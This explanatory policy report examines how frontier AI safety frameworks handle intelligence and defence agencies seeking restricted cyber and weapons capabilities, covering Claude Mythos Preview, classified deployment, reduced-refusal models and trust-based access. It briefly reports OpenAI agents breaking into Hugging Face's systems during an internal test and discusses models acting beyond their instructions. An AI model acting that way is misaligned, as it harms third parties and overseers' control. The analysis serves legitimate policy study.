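# National-security customers and the AI capabilities that safety frameworks classify as dangerous

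## What safety frameworks restrict and why defence and intelligence agencies want it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which identify the model abilities that could lead to large-scale harm and the protections each one requires. Defence and intelligence agencies use some of these abilities in their ordinary work, especially breaking into computer systems. A developer may therefore judge a model too dangerous to sell to the public because of an ability that an agency of its own government wants to use.

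This happened in April 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It had decided against a general release of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the decision largely to its skill in cybersecurity. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Twelve days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was using it. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* later reported that the agency was using the model for attacks, while other institutions were using it to build defences.

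Anthropic could not easily have offered only the defensive half of this ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic did not specifically train the model to attack software. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

### Frameworks and thresholds

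The first safety frameworks appeared in late 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a primer on the idea and Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a policy. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. All twelve describe measures against misuse of deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development. The policies most often address biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only a few, such as those of Google DeepMind and Nvidia, address persuasion.

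Safety frameworks exclude most AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of developers, limits them to risks with four features: the model adds something that existing tools do not offer, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen too fast to reverse.

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which the developer must take new measures. OpenAI's framework has two: a model at "High" must have strong safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not a release is planned. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, because Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected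 systems without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview had a different basis. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework. The company held the model back on its own judgement, so giving it to an intelligence agency did not in itself break the framework's rules. The case is better evidence of what Anthropic considered dangerous in public hands than of what its framework forbids.

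### Threat models, uplift, safeguards and zero-days

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with the AI model's help, and by what steps. In a simple threat model for cyberattacks, a criminal group with little technical skill might ask an AI model to find a flaw in software that hospitals use and write the attack, then lock the patients' records and demand a ransom. The developer can intervene at each step. If the user is someone else, the later steps may also change.

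Uplift is how much more a given person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at their company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a complete, working attack by morning. An engineer who writes such attacks for a living would presumably work faster and produce more of them with the same model, but gain no new ability. Uplift also depends on which earlier tools the model is compared with. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses the tools of 2023, while OpenAI's threshold for novices uses those of 2021.

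Safeguards are measures that keep a model's abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering requests and answers to block some of them, limiting who gets an account, and protecting the model's files against theft. Developers combine safeguards because any one may fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes relying mainly on isolated computers and monitoring during training, then giving more weight to the model behaving well and to controls in the surrounding system once people outside the company can use it. The most restrictive safeguard is to withhold a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

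A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The oldest one that Mythos Preview had found by April 2026 was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A faulty comparison of two numbers let anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over a network crash it with a message that the system should have rejected. N-days are flaws that are already public but that some owners have yet to fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are more dangerous than zero-days in some respects, since the published fix guides an attacker to the flaw.

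Zero-days are useful to intelligence agencies because the target has no patch to install. A zero-day keeps that value only while the software's maker does not know about it, so an agency that intends to use one has to keep it secret instead of reporting it the way a defender would.

### Measuring an ability and judging a risk

Developers assess how well a model performs a task separately from how much harm its release would cause, and performance is easier to measure. Anthropic's researchers gave two models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, all since repaired, and counted how often each model turned one into a working attack. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These counts come from the developer, and outsiders could check only part of its wider claims at the time, because software makers had fully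 repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found and Anthropic would not publish the rest. Anthropic did hire outside experts to review a sample of 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

A count is not enough to judge the risk, as Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons in the same system card shows. The company found that the model could give specific, actionable information that might save even experts substantial time. It still rated the chance of a catastrophe from known weapons of this type as "very low but not negligible", because it relied on its filters, its access controls and the security of the model's files. It added that real-world risk depends on things that testing the model does not capture, such as unwritten laboratory skills and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

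The Frontier Model Forum describes the same division as two thresholds applied in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without further protection. If it does, the developer asks whether release would be acceptable with safeguards in place, given how well they are expected to work and how well society could absorb a failure. Meta also grades the risk by the planned setting, so a model for internal use and one that anybody can download may get different ratings.

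One of Anthropic's tests is relevant to customers who have their own expertise. The company asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies the abilities people already have, but said it did not know how far the model might speed up weapons work by people with existing expertise. That uncertainty applies more to state weapons programmes than to lone amateurs.

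### The agencies

National-security customers are defence, intelligence and weapons agencies, and alliances of states, that buy or receive access to a model. The restricted capabilities most relevant to each customer depend on its job.

| Body | What it does | Nearest restricted ability |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (US) | Intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks for intelligence, protects US systems that carry secrets | Finding and exploiting zero-days |
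| Cyber Command (US) | Defends military networks and disrupts those of adversaries | Running cyberattacks from start to finish |
| Special Operations Command (US) | Directs special forces, including units that try to influence foreign audiences | Persuasion |
| Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories (US Energy Department) | Design and maintain nuclear warheads, and study weapons that others might build | Knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
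| GCHQ, National Cyber Force and AWE (UK) | Respectively intercept communications and protect networks, conduct offensive cyber operations, and build warheads | The same as for their US counterparts |
| NATO | Coordinates the defence of its member states and protects its own networks, but relies on members for offensive cyber operations | Cyber defence, and agents that assist military staff |

The public record of what defence and intelligence agencies have asked for is uneven, and fullest for the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency was also taking a key part in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models, so it helps to examine the models it would like to use. The NSA also has a defensive interest in them. In December 2026, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*,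 it urged government bodies to replace encryption that AI and quantum computers might one day break. Analysts who know what a model can attack can give better advice on defence, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency wanted a model for attack or defence.

British intelligence has access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, Axios reported. In November 2026, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month.

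### Classified deployment

Users of a commercial model send text over the internet to computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The developer's filters inspect the text on the way. The developer can also keep records, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and replace the model overnight if someone finds a way around its refusals.

On a classified network, the model runs on government-approved computers with no connection to the public internet, and only people with a security clearance may work with it. The requests are also secret, since a question about a flaw in a particular router could reveal whom the agency is watching. The model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, and filters can stay in place if the contract provides for them. The developer's staff largely stop monitoring use unless the agency lets cleared employees look, and the agency must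 approve any correction to the model before it takes effect. The developer's control therefore depends on terms that the public seldom sees in full.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, traces the arrangement to June 2024, when Anthropic stated that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, and by May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them after a dispute with the department over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

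Outside researchers who test public models for weaknesses cannot get accounts on these networks. System cards describe tests of a model but not how customers later used it. When reporters asked about Mythos, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny using it. Most public information comes from company statements, contract announcements, court cases and unnamed officials. These sources are more reliable about which agency has which model than about what the agency does with it.

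### Three kinds of request

An agency that wants a restricted capability may ask the developer for access to the model, a version that refuses less, or help adapting the model to an operation. News reports tend to use the word "access" for all three, though each leaves the developer with a different degree of control.

An agency gets access to a restricted model by joining a list of approved users, and it receives the same model as the others. *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme that distributes Mythos Preview, names a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. According to one of Axios' sources, the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. The safeguards are the list and any terms that come with membership. The government can also narrow the list. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*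 (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the agency's staff lost access to a later Anthropic model in June.

A reduced-refusal version is a model changed or configured to carry out requests that the public version declines. A developer can exempt approved users from a filter that sits outside the model, as Anthropic's system card allows in biology and chemistry, or it can alter the model's own behaviour. Altering the model for an agency would need little new engineering, because developers already know how to do it. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, to learn the full extent of its abilities. The harder decision is whether a copy with few refusals should exist outside the developer's control, where preventing misuse would depend more on the agency's discipline and security.

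When a developer helps adapt a model to an operation, its own staff become involved in the work. Software built around a model can add a great deal to what it does. To find flaws in a program, Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview rank every file by how likely it was to contain one, set many copies to work on different files in parallel, and had a final copy check whether each reported flaw was real and important. In other experiments, such software let the model turn flaws into attacks with no human intervention. Someone who built the equivalent for an intelligence agency would be contributing to the capability as well as supplying it. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays a Financial Times report, Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and customise it. It is unclear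 whether they assist with live operations. OpenAI's help with the NATO exercise is also this kind of assistance, though an exercise has no real target.

All of these requests raise the issue of whether a capability is dangerous in itself or only in certain hands. If the same model goes to a state agency instead of the general public, does the harm that the threshold exists to prevent become less likely or less severe by enough to justify fewer safeguards? The two steps that the Frontier Model Forum describes allow either answer. The first concerns the model, and a model that can write an attack can write it for anyone. The second concerns a particular release, where the developer has to consider who will hold the model. In practice the two steps overlap, because many thresholds already specify a particular user, often a novice or a small group with malicious intent.

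## Whom the thresholds assume as the user

If a threshold describes the user as a novice or a small group with malicious intent, an intelligence agency can argue that the developer meant someone else, since the agency is neither. The agency has to rely on other clauses, such as those on trusted users, when the threshold doesn't specify a user.

Most published thresholds for cyber capabilities mention no user. Most of those for biological and chemical weapons are based on the help a model gives to novices. A few, all of them about weapons, are based on the help it gives to experts or state programmes.

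A threshold that mentions novices can still apply when the customer is an expert, because developers assess the model rather than the customer. The reference to novices determines how capable the model must be for the threshold to apply and which harm the safeguards should prevent. If the safeguards are meant to stop novices from making weapons, a government laboratory that keeps novices away from the model has arguably provided one itself.

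### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical, without specifying a user. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, given tools, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

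OpenAI refers to users only when it describes the harm it fears. At High, it fears that "malicious cyber activity" will grow in volume until attackers gain on defenders. At Critical, it fears a "catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI defines neither "malicious" nor "unilateral", and an agency's request could depend on both. Governments tend to call the operations of criminals and rival states malicious, but seldom their own. An agency would have more trouble arguing that "unilateral" doesn't apply to it. An intelligence service that breaks into a foreign military network on its own government's orders acts unilaterally in the ordinary sense of the word, and military systems are among the targets OpenAI lists. The wording equally allows a narrower reading, in which "unilateral actors" are lone groups that nobody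 can restrain, and an agency answerable to courts and a legislature would not be one.

When OpenAI applied the Critical level to Astra, it wrote that its safeguards must stop "malicious actors" from using the model to attack hardened systems. It also wrote that they must detect and contain harmful actions the model takes without authorisation, and this second requirement applies whoever the customer is.

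A model reaches the cyber level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, when it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google mentions no user here either. It defines misuse as the use of a model by "threat actors" to cause harm, but does not define that term. The cyber entry mentions states only as possible thieves. Google notes that a model this useful for attacks might interest "well-resourced state actors", but recommends security designed against insiders and well-funded groups outside governments. It reasons that automated defences could respond to a theft, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. Google thus accepted some risk that a hostile state would obtain the model. A domestic agency could cite this when asking for authorised access to the same model, though Google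 was weighing security against innovation and did not call a state's possession of the model harmless.

Google's level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, also leaves out the user. It describes only the people whose beliefs and behaviour the model would change "in identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories in 2025.

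OpenAI specifies a user for one cyber level in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The document explains how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its middle cyber tier repeats the High definition almost word for word, but adds that the model provides the uplift "to small organizations". The top tier repeats the Critical definition, which mentions no user.

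OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the newer text does not replace the older one. The added phrase is still good evidence that OpenAI pictures the user at the High threshold as a small group that gains the reach of a much larger one. The NSA already has that reach. But the same document describes the cyber risk as including a large increase in "the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations", a phrase not limited to small groups or criminals.

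The two OpenAI texts also set different thresholds for harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in losses, from a single incident. An attack on a power grid could exceed the lower threshold and stay well below the higher one, so which framework applies could matter to an agency that wants to use a model for more than spying.

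Other companies' 2025 frameworks differed on whether to specify the attacker. Amazon's cyber threshold assumed a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, who could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Meta described only the attack, for example the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a subject for further investigation, which fits its later statement that its framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Companies revise these documents often, so some of this wording may have changed.

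### Thresholds based on help to novices

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Beside the threshold, it lists the harm as more frequent terrorism by "non-state actors". The threshold and the harm both leave out states here, so a government laboratory has a strong argument that OpenAI was not thinking of it.

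Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is based on how much a model would help "low to medium resourced actors", compared with what they could do without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower level with the same users, for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Google also relies on this assumption about users when deciding how to protect the model's files. It reasons that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable thieves, so it recommends only moderately strong security. That reasoning would not apply to a copy on a weapons laboratory's network, where the likely thieves would be the intelligence services of rival states.

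Biology and cyber thresholds probably assume different users because the two kinds of attack are difficult for different reasons. With a known pathogen, the main obstacle is skill. Experts can already work with it and amateurs cannot, so developers watch for models that would let amateurs do so. In cyber operations, OpenAI is concerned with bottlenecks that skilled attackers also face. A criminal group with good engineers can attack only as many hospitals as they have time for. A model that removes this limit helps experts as well as beginners, so a threshold written around beginners would miss much of the danger.

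### Thresholds based on help to experts or states

OpenAI does assume an expert user for its Critical biological level, which a model reaches if it enables "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities put in their gravest class. A model also reaches this level, with no user involved, if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. OpenAI describes the resulting harm as "proliferating" the ability to create such a threat. Proliferation usually means spread to those who lack something, so it is unclear whether helping a state that already has an advanced biological programme would count.

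A model that only makes experts' present work easier does not cross a threshold. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework places a model that gives experts "minor uplift", or lowers barriers for them, in the lowest of three tiers for these weapons. A government scientist could therefore get useful help from a model that has crossed no threshold. The restrictions begin when the model can also help a novice make a known weapon or an expert make a new one.

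Anthropic went furthest in writing states into a threshold. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set the upper level for weapons at substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. Because this treated a state programme as the dangerous user, a government laboratory could hardly have argued that the threshold was about amateurs. The American laboratories could still have argued that they are much better funded than that, and that Anthropic must have meant countries trying to catch up. The 2026 version doesn't mention state programmes. It bases the upper level on new chemical and biological weapons with the potential for exceptional damage, and gives expert-backed teams as an example of who might use the model to make them.

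OpenAI's entry on nuclear weapons covers a model that helps someone develop or gain access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". This describes a country or group that hides its programme from inspectors, not the United States or Britain, which openly maintain warheads. OpenAI lists nuclear weapons as a research category, which means it studies the risk without setting levels for it, and it proposes strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The agencies that might ask for nuclear help are therefore among those that would advise OpenAI on how dangerous that help is.

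### The "net new" criterion

Before OpenAI sets thresholds in an area, it decides whether to track that area. One of its five tests is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it as described with existing tools and without frontier AI. The description can include the scale of the harm, the cost of causing it and who causes it (in OpenAI's words, "by that threat actor, or for that cost"). A pandemic caused by a known virus is not new in itself, but an amateur causing one would be.

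An agency could apply the test to its own use of a model. If a harm counts only when it is new for whoever causes it, the NSA's use adds little, because the NSA already found zero-days and broke into foreign networks before it had a model.

The argument has some force, because uplift to an expert body is often smaller than uplift to a beginner. But OpenAI wrote the test to choose areas of risk, not to judge customers. It applied the test to cybersecurity as a whole and kept the area on its list, and the framework does not provide for repeating the test for each new customer. The test also considers scale and cost. If an agency's analysts find a handful of usable flaws a year and could find hundreds with a model, the result could be new under OpenAI's wording, because the agency could not previously find that many at that price.

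The argument would also be hard to check, because OpenAI would need to know what the agency could already do, and agencies keep the size of their zero-day stockpiles secret. The company would have to rely on the agency's account, or on employees with clearances who could not explain their conclusion to colleagues.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It also set a stricter rule for cybersecurity, under which it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

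On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI said it was changing the framework because early evidence suggested that Astra might be at the Critical cyber level, and because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test in July.

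OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks later. It had paused or delayed parts of the model's development, and it judged the new safeguards good enough for release under the existing framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public text. If so, OpenAI reached the Critical level before making the update it had expected to make first. It described Astra's safeguards in a public blog post about that model, not as a general standard.

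The changes OpenAI announced in August concern the model's behaviour, not the customer's identity. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training computers, required more evidence that models behave as intended, and began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation should come before any further large training run of a certain kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify that practice.

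The April 2025 text lists monitoring of users as one of several safeguards OpenAI may choose from. By November, the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. If the new framework requires monitoring, it could affect agencies indirectly, because a customer on a classified network would need cleared staff to do it, or an exemption.

### Trusted users and marginal risk

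Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework has an exception for governments, though both mention them in other roles. OpenAI consults the US government on risks and may refer abuse to the police. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model at one of its main thresholds poses an unmitigated danger to public safety. But each framework has general clauses that an agency could use, and the most important is OpenAI's clause on trust.

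To release a model with High capability, OpenAI must show that it has addressed every plausible known way a malicious user could cause severe harm. It can do this with "one or more" of three claims. The first is that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and resists attempts to trick it. The second is that monitoring would catch users before they did unacceptable harm. The third, "Trust-based Access", is that the people given access will not use the model in a way that creates the severe risk in question. Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI could remove refusals for a customer it trusts and still comply with its framework.

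OpenAI's examples of how to establish trust include an existing customer relationship, identity checks and special usage policies for particular customers. The terms of access may also vary by customer, including whether the customer may retrain the model or hold its files. All of this is possible for an intelligence agency, and most of it is easier than for a private security firm, because OpenAI knows exactly who the customer is. But OpenAI offers these examples for models at High, and it has not published an equivalent list for models at Critical, the level the best cyber models have now reached.

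Under the clause, OpenAI only has to trust that the agency will not cause severe harm as the framework defines it. Many people oppose an agency reading a foreign minister's email, but that would not cause anything close to thousands of deaths.

Google relies more on the size of a release than on the kind of customer. It considers the scope of the deployment when judging the risk that remains after safeguards, and notes that "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk". Under a footnote, Google may skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It may do so even when the model has reached a threshold, although for the main thresholds the body must have a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. Google's glossary defines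 these low-risk releases as small, private and restricted to particular outside groups or organisations. A release to an intelligence agency would fit that definition, unless the agency gave the model to thousands of analysts.

Google already treats its own employees differently from outside users. It requires safeguards against misuse only for releases outside the company, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough for employees. An agency could argue that its staff have passed stricter checks than Google's, but Google would have no power to investigate misuse inside the agency as it can among its own employees.

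The 2025 frameworks of two other companies were more explicit. Anthropic allowed itself to share versions with reduced safeguards with trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, secure access and logging, gave equal assurance. xAI wrote that it might reserve the full abilities of a future version of its Grok model for trusted parties, partners and "government agencies". This wording comes closest to treating governments as an exception, but it leaves open which governments qualify and what they may do with the model.

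Marginal-risk clauses allow a developer to relax its safeguards when a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. They are of limited help to an agency because they depend on what other AI developers have released, not on what the agency can already do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's.

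If a rival gave an agency a cyber model without refusals on a classified network, and the agency asked OpenAI to match it, OpenAI would struggle to confirm what the rival had supplied and could have difficulty publicly acknowledging its own change. Google's version is looser, but it compares a model only with "publicly available models", which excludes models on classified networks.

### An intelligence agency asks for a model without refusals

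Suppose an intelligence agency asks an AI developer in its own country for the developer's best cyber model with the refusals removed. The agency will run the model on a classified network and use it to break into foreign systems.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the model is at Critical whatever the agency intends. The change in deployment would probably need its own review, because OpenAI reapplies the framework when a significant change in deployment conditions makes its earlier safety report inapplicable. Without refusals, and with little monitoring by its own staff, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on trust in the agency, so it would have to decide whether the agency's operations could lead to severe harm. That is easier to decide for espionage than for sabotage of industrial systems. OpenAI would also have to show that the model will not go beyond its instructions, which trust in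 the agency does not help establish.

The Frontier Governance Framework places the model in its top cyber tier. OpenAI fits its safeguards to the model's "release and distribution strategy", which would favour a customer that keeps the model on a closed network. OpenAI would also have to document why the remaining risk is acceptable and apply the much lower limits on deaths and financial losses.

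Google would have to decide whether the model reaches its cyber level, and then whether a private release to one organisation is safe enough. The wording favours the agency, since a single customer is in one sense a small deployment. A safety case would still have to address what that customer plans to do, because Google also weighs the likelihood and consequences of misuse. Anthropic's framework would probably not decide the matter, since it has no formal cyber threshold.

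| Framework | Does the top cyber model cross a threshold? | What would favour the agency | What the developer would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes, at Critical, with no user mentioned | Trust-based access | Whether the agency could cause severe harm, whether the model stays within its instructions, and what the standard for Critical is |
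| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes, in the top tier, with no user mentioned | Safeguards that take the method of distribution into account | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given limits of 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes, if it adds to expected harm on a severe scale, with no user mentioned | Small, private deployment | A safety case and approval by an internal body |
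| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No formal cyber threshold | No framework rule to overcome | The company's own judgement |

These texts neither forbid the sale outright nor guarantee it. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, though the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may shorten or redact what it publishes, for example to protect safety. For a model on a classified network, the public might never learn which of the three claims the company relied on.

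## Which parts of the risk change when a state agency holds the capability

Even if a developer such as OpenAI fully trusts an agency's intentions, a foreign intelligence service could steal the agency's copy of the model, the model could attack something nobody told it to attack, or a rival government could respond in kind. To compare an agency with other holders, the developer has to ask of each harm whether the agency makes it more or less likely and whether the damage would be larger or smaller.

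### Expected harm, route by route

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts as an expected loss of $1 million. When harm can come about in several ways, the expected harms add up. For a holder *h*:

H(h) = p₁(h) × s₁(h) + p₂(h) × s₂(h) + … + p₅(h) × s₅(h)

Each p is the probability that harm arrives by one route during a given period, and each s is the severity if it does. Both may depend on who the holder is. The routes are:

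- deliberate misuse by the holder
- theft or leak from the holder
- the model acting beyond its instructions
- rivals copying the capability or retaliating
- abuse against the holder's own population

For a public release, the holder is everyone who can open an account, including the minority who mean harm.

Few people would deny that some of these numbers depend on who holds the capability. The dispute is over whether the total risk falls when the holder is an agency instead of the public, and the two sides often have different routes in mind. An official who points to an agency's legal oversight is talking about deliberate misuse, while a critic who points to stolen hacking tools is talking about theft, so both can be right.

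The formula is a way of keeping track of the risks, and nobody can fill it in with real figures. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) describe each cyber risk as a combination of an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. They judge the total risk against a standard stated in words, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold. They also point out that individually acceptable risks may be unacceptable together, which matters for a state holder because its risk may consist of several small terms.

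Their template begins with the least skilled attackers, reasoning that a model too weak to help them is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This shortcut doesn't help with a model as capable as Mythos Preview or Astra, and the frameworks offer little to replace it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the forum's members as concerned mainly with low-skilled attackers, although several of their thresholds name no user. It says frameworks generally do not discuss how highly skilled and well-resourced attackers might use a model. The forum adds that such attackers may gain less from a model and be more attentive to international norms, but could also do great harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its top cyber level also covers a model that lets "a well-resourced and expert actor" carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended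 targets.

### Deliberate misuse

When a state agency holds the capability, deliberate misuse is probably less likely but more severe. Some members of the public want to extort money from hospitals, and a few would like to kill large numbers of people. An intelligence agency in a stable democracy has neither aim. But it has trained staff, knowledge of its targets and sometimes existing access to their networks, so its operations can do far more damage than a criminal's.

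The NotPetya attack is evidence on the severity of the risk. In June 2017, malware that wrecked the computers it reached spread from Ukraine across the world. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military, calling the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine and "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The cybersecurity firm ESET put 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The rest fell on bystanders, including the shipping company Maersk, which lost $300 million. Ports closed in several parts of the world.

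The NotPetya attack by Russia's military shows that a state targeting one country can harm many others. It is weak evidence of how often an American or British agency would cause such harm. Russia's military is not a customer of any American AI developer, and an agency with stricter legal review might have held back or built a tool that spread less.

The White House estimated the damage in billions of dollars, an amount between the harm thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks. A state operation could do as much damage as the costliest cyberattack on record without counting as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

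If the agency only spies, this part of the risk is likely to be smaller than for a public release. If it sabotages power stations or military systems, the higher severity may outweigh the lower probability. OpenAI's definitions refer to deaths and dollars regardless of the victims' nationality, so a developer that applies them as written also has to count harm to the target country. In weapons work, treaties forbid some purposes to governments as well as to private groups, which leaves less room for arguments based on who holds the capability.

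### Theft and the case of EternalBlue

The best-documented theft of a state's hacking tools included EternalBlue, which the NSA built to exploit a flaw it had found in how Windows shares files and printers over a network. The tool let the NSA run its own code on unprotected Windows machines it could reach, and the agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that a former NSA official called the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal". Another former employee had feared that a target would discover the tool and turn it on the United States, leaving the whole Defense Department vulnerable.

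A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools. Once the agency learned of the possible theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The group tried to auction the tools, found no buyer, and published them on 14 April. Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018) counts 30 exploits and seven other tools in that release, all working within a single framework, so people who downloaded it had little left to build. One of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the attacks that made EternalBlue famous, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017).

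On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, locking users' files and demanding payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) says it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Britain's National Health Service was among the worst affected, though it was not the specific target. WannaCry disrupted at least 34% of the health trusts in England and led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to *NHS cyber attack*, by the ICO, the British data-protection regulator. In five areas patients had to travel further for emergency care. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by activating an off switch he had found in the program. NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, followed six weeks later.

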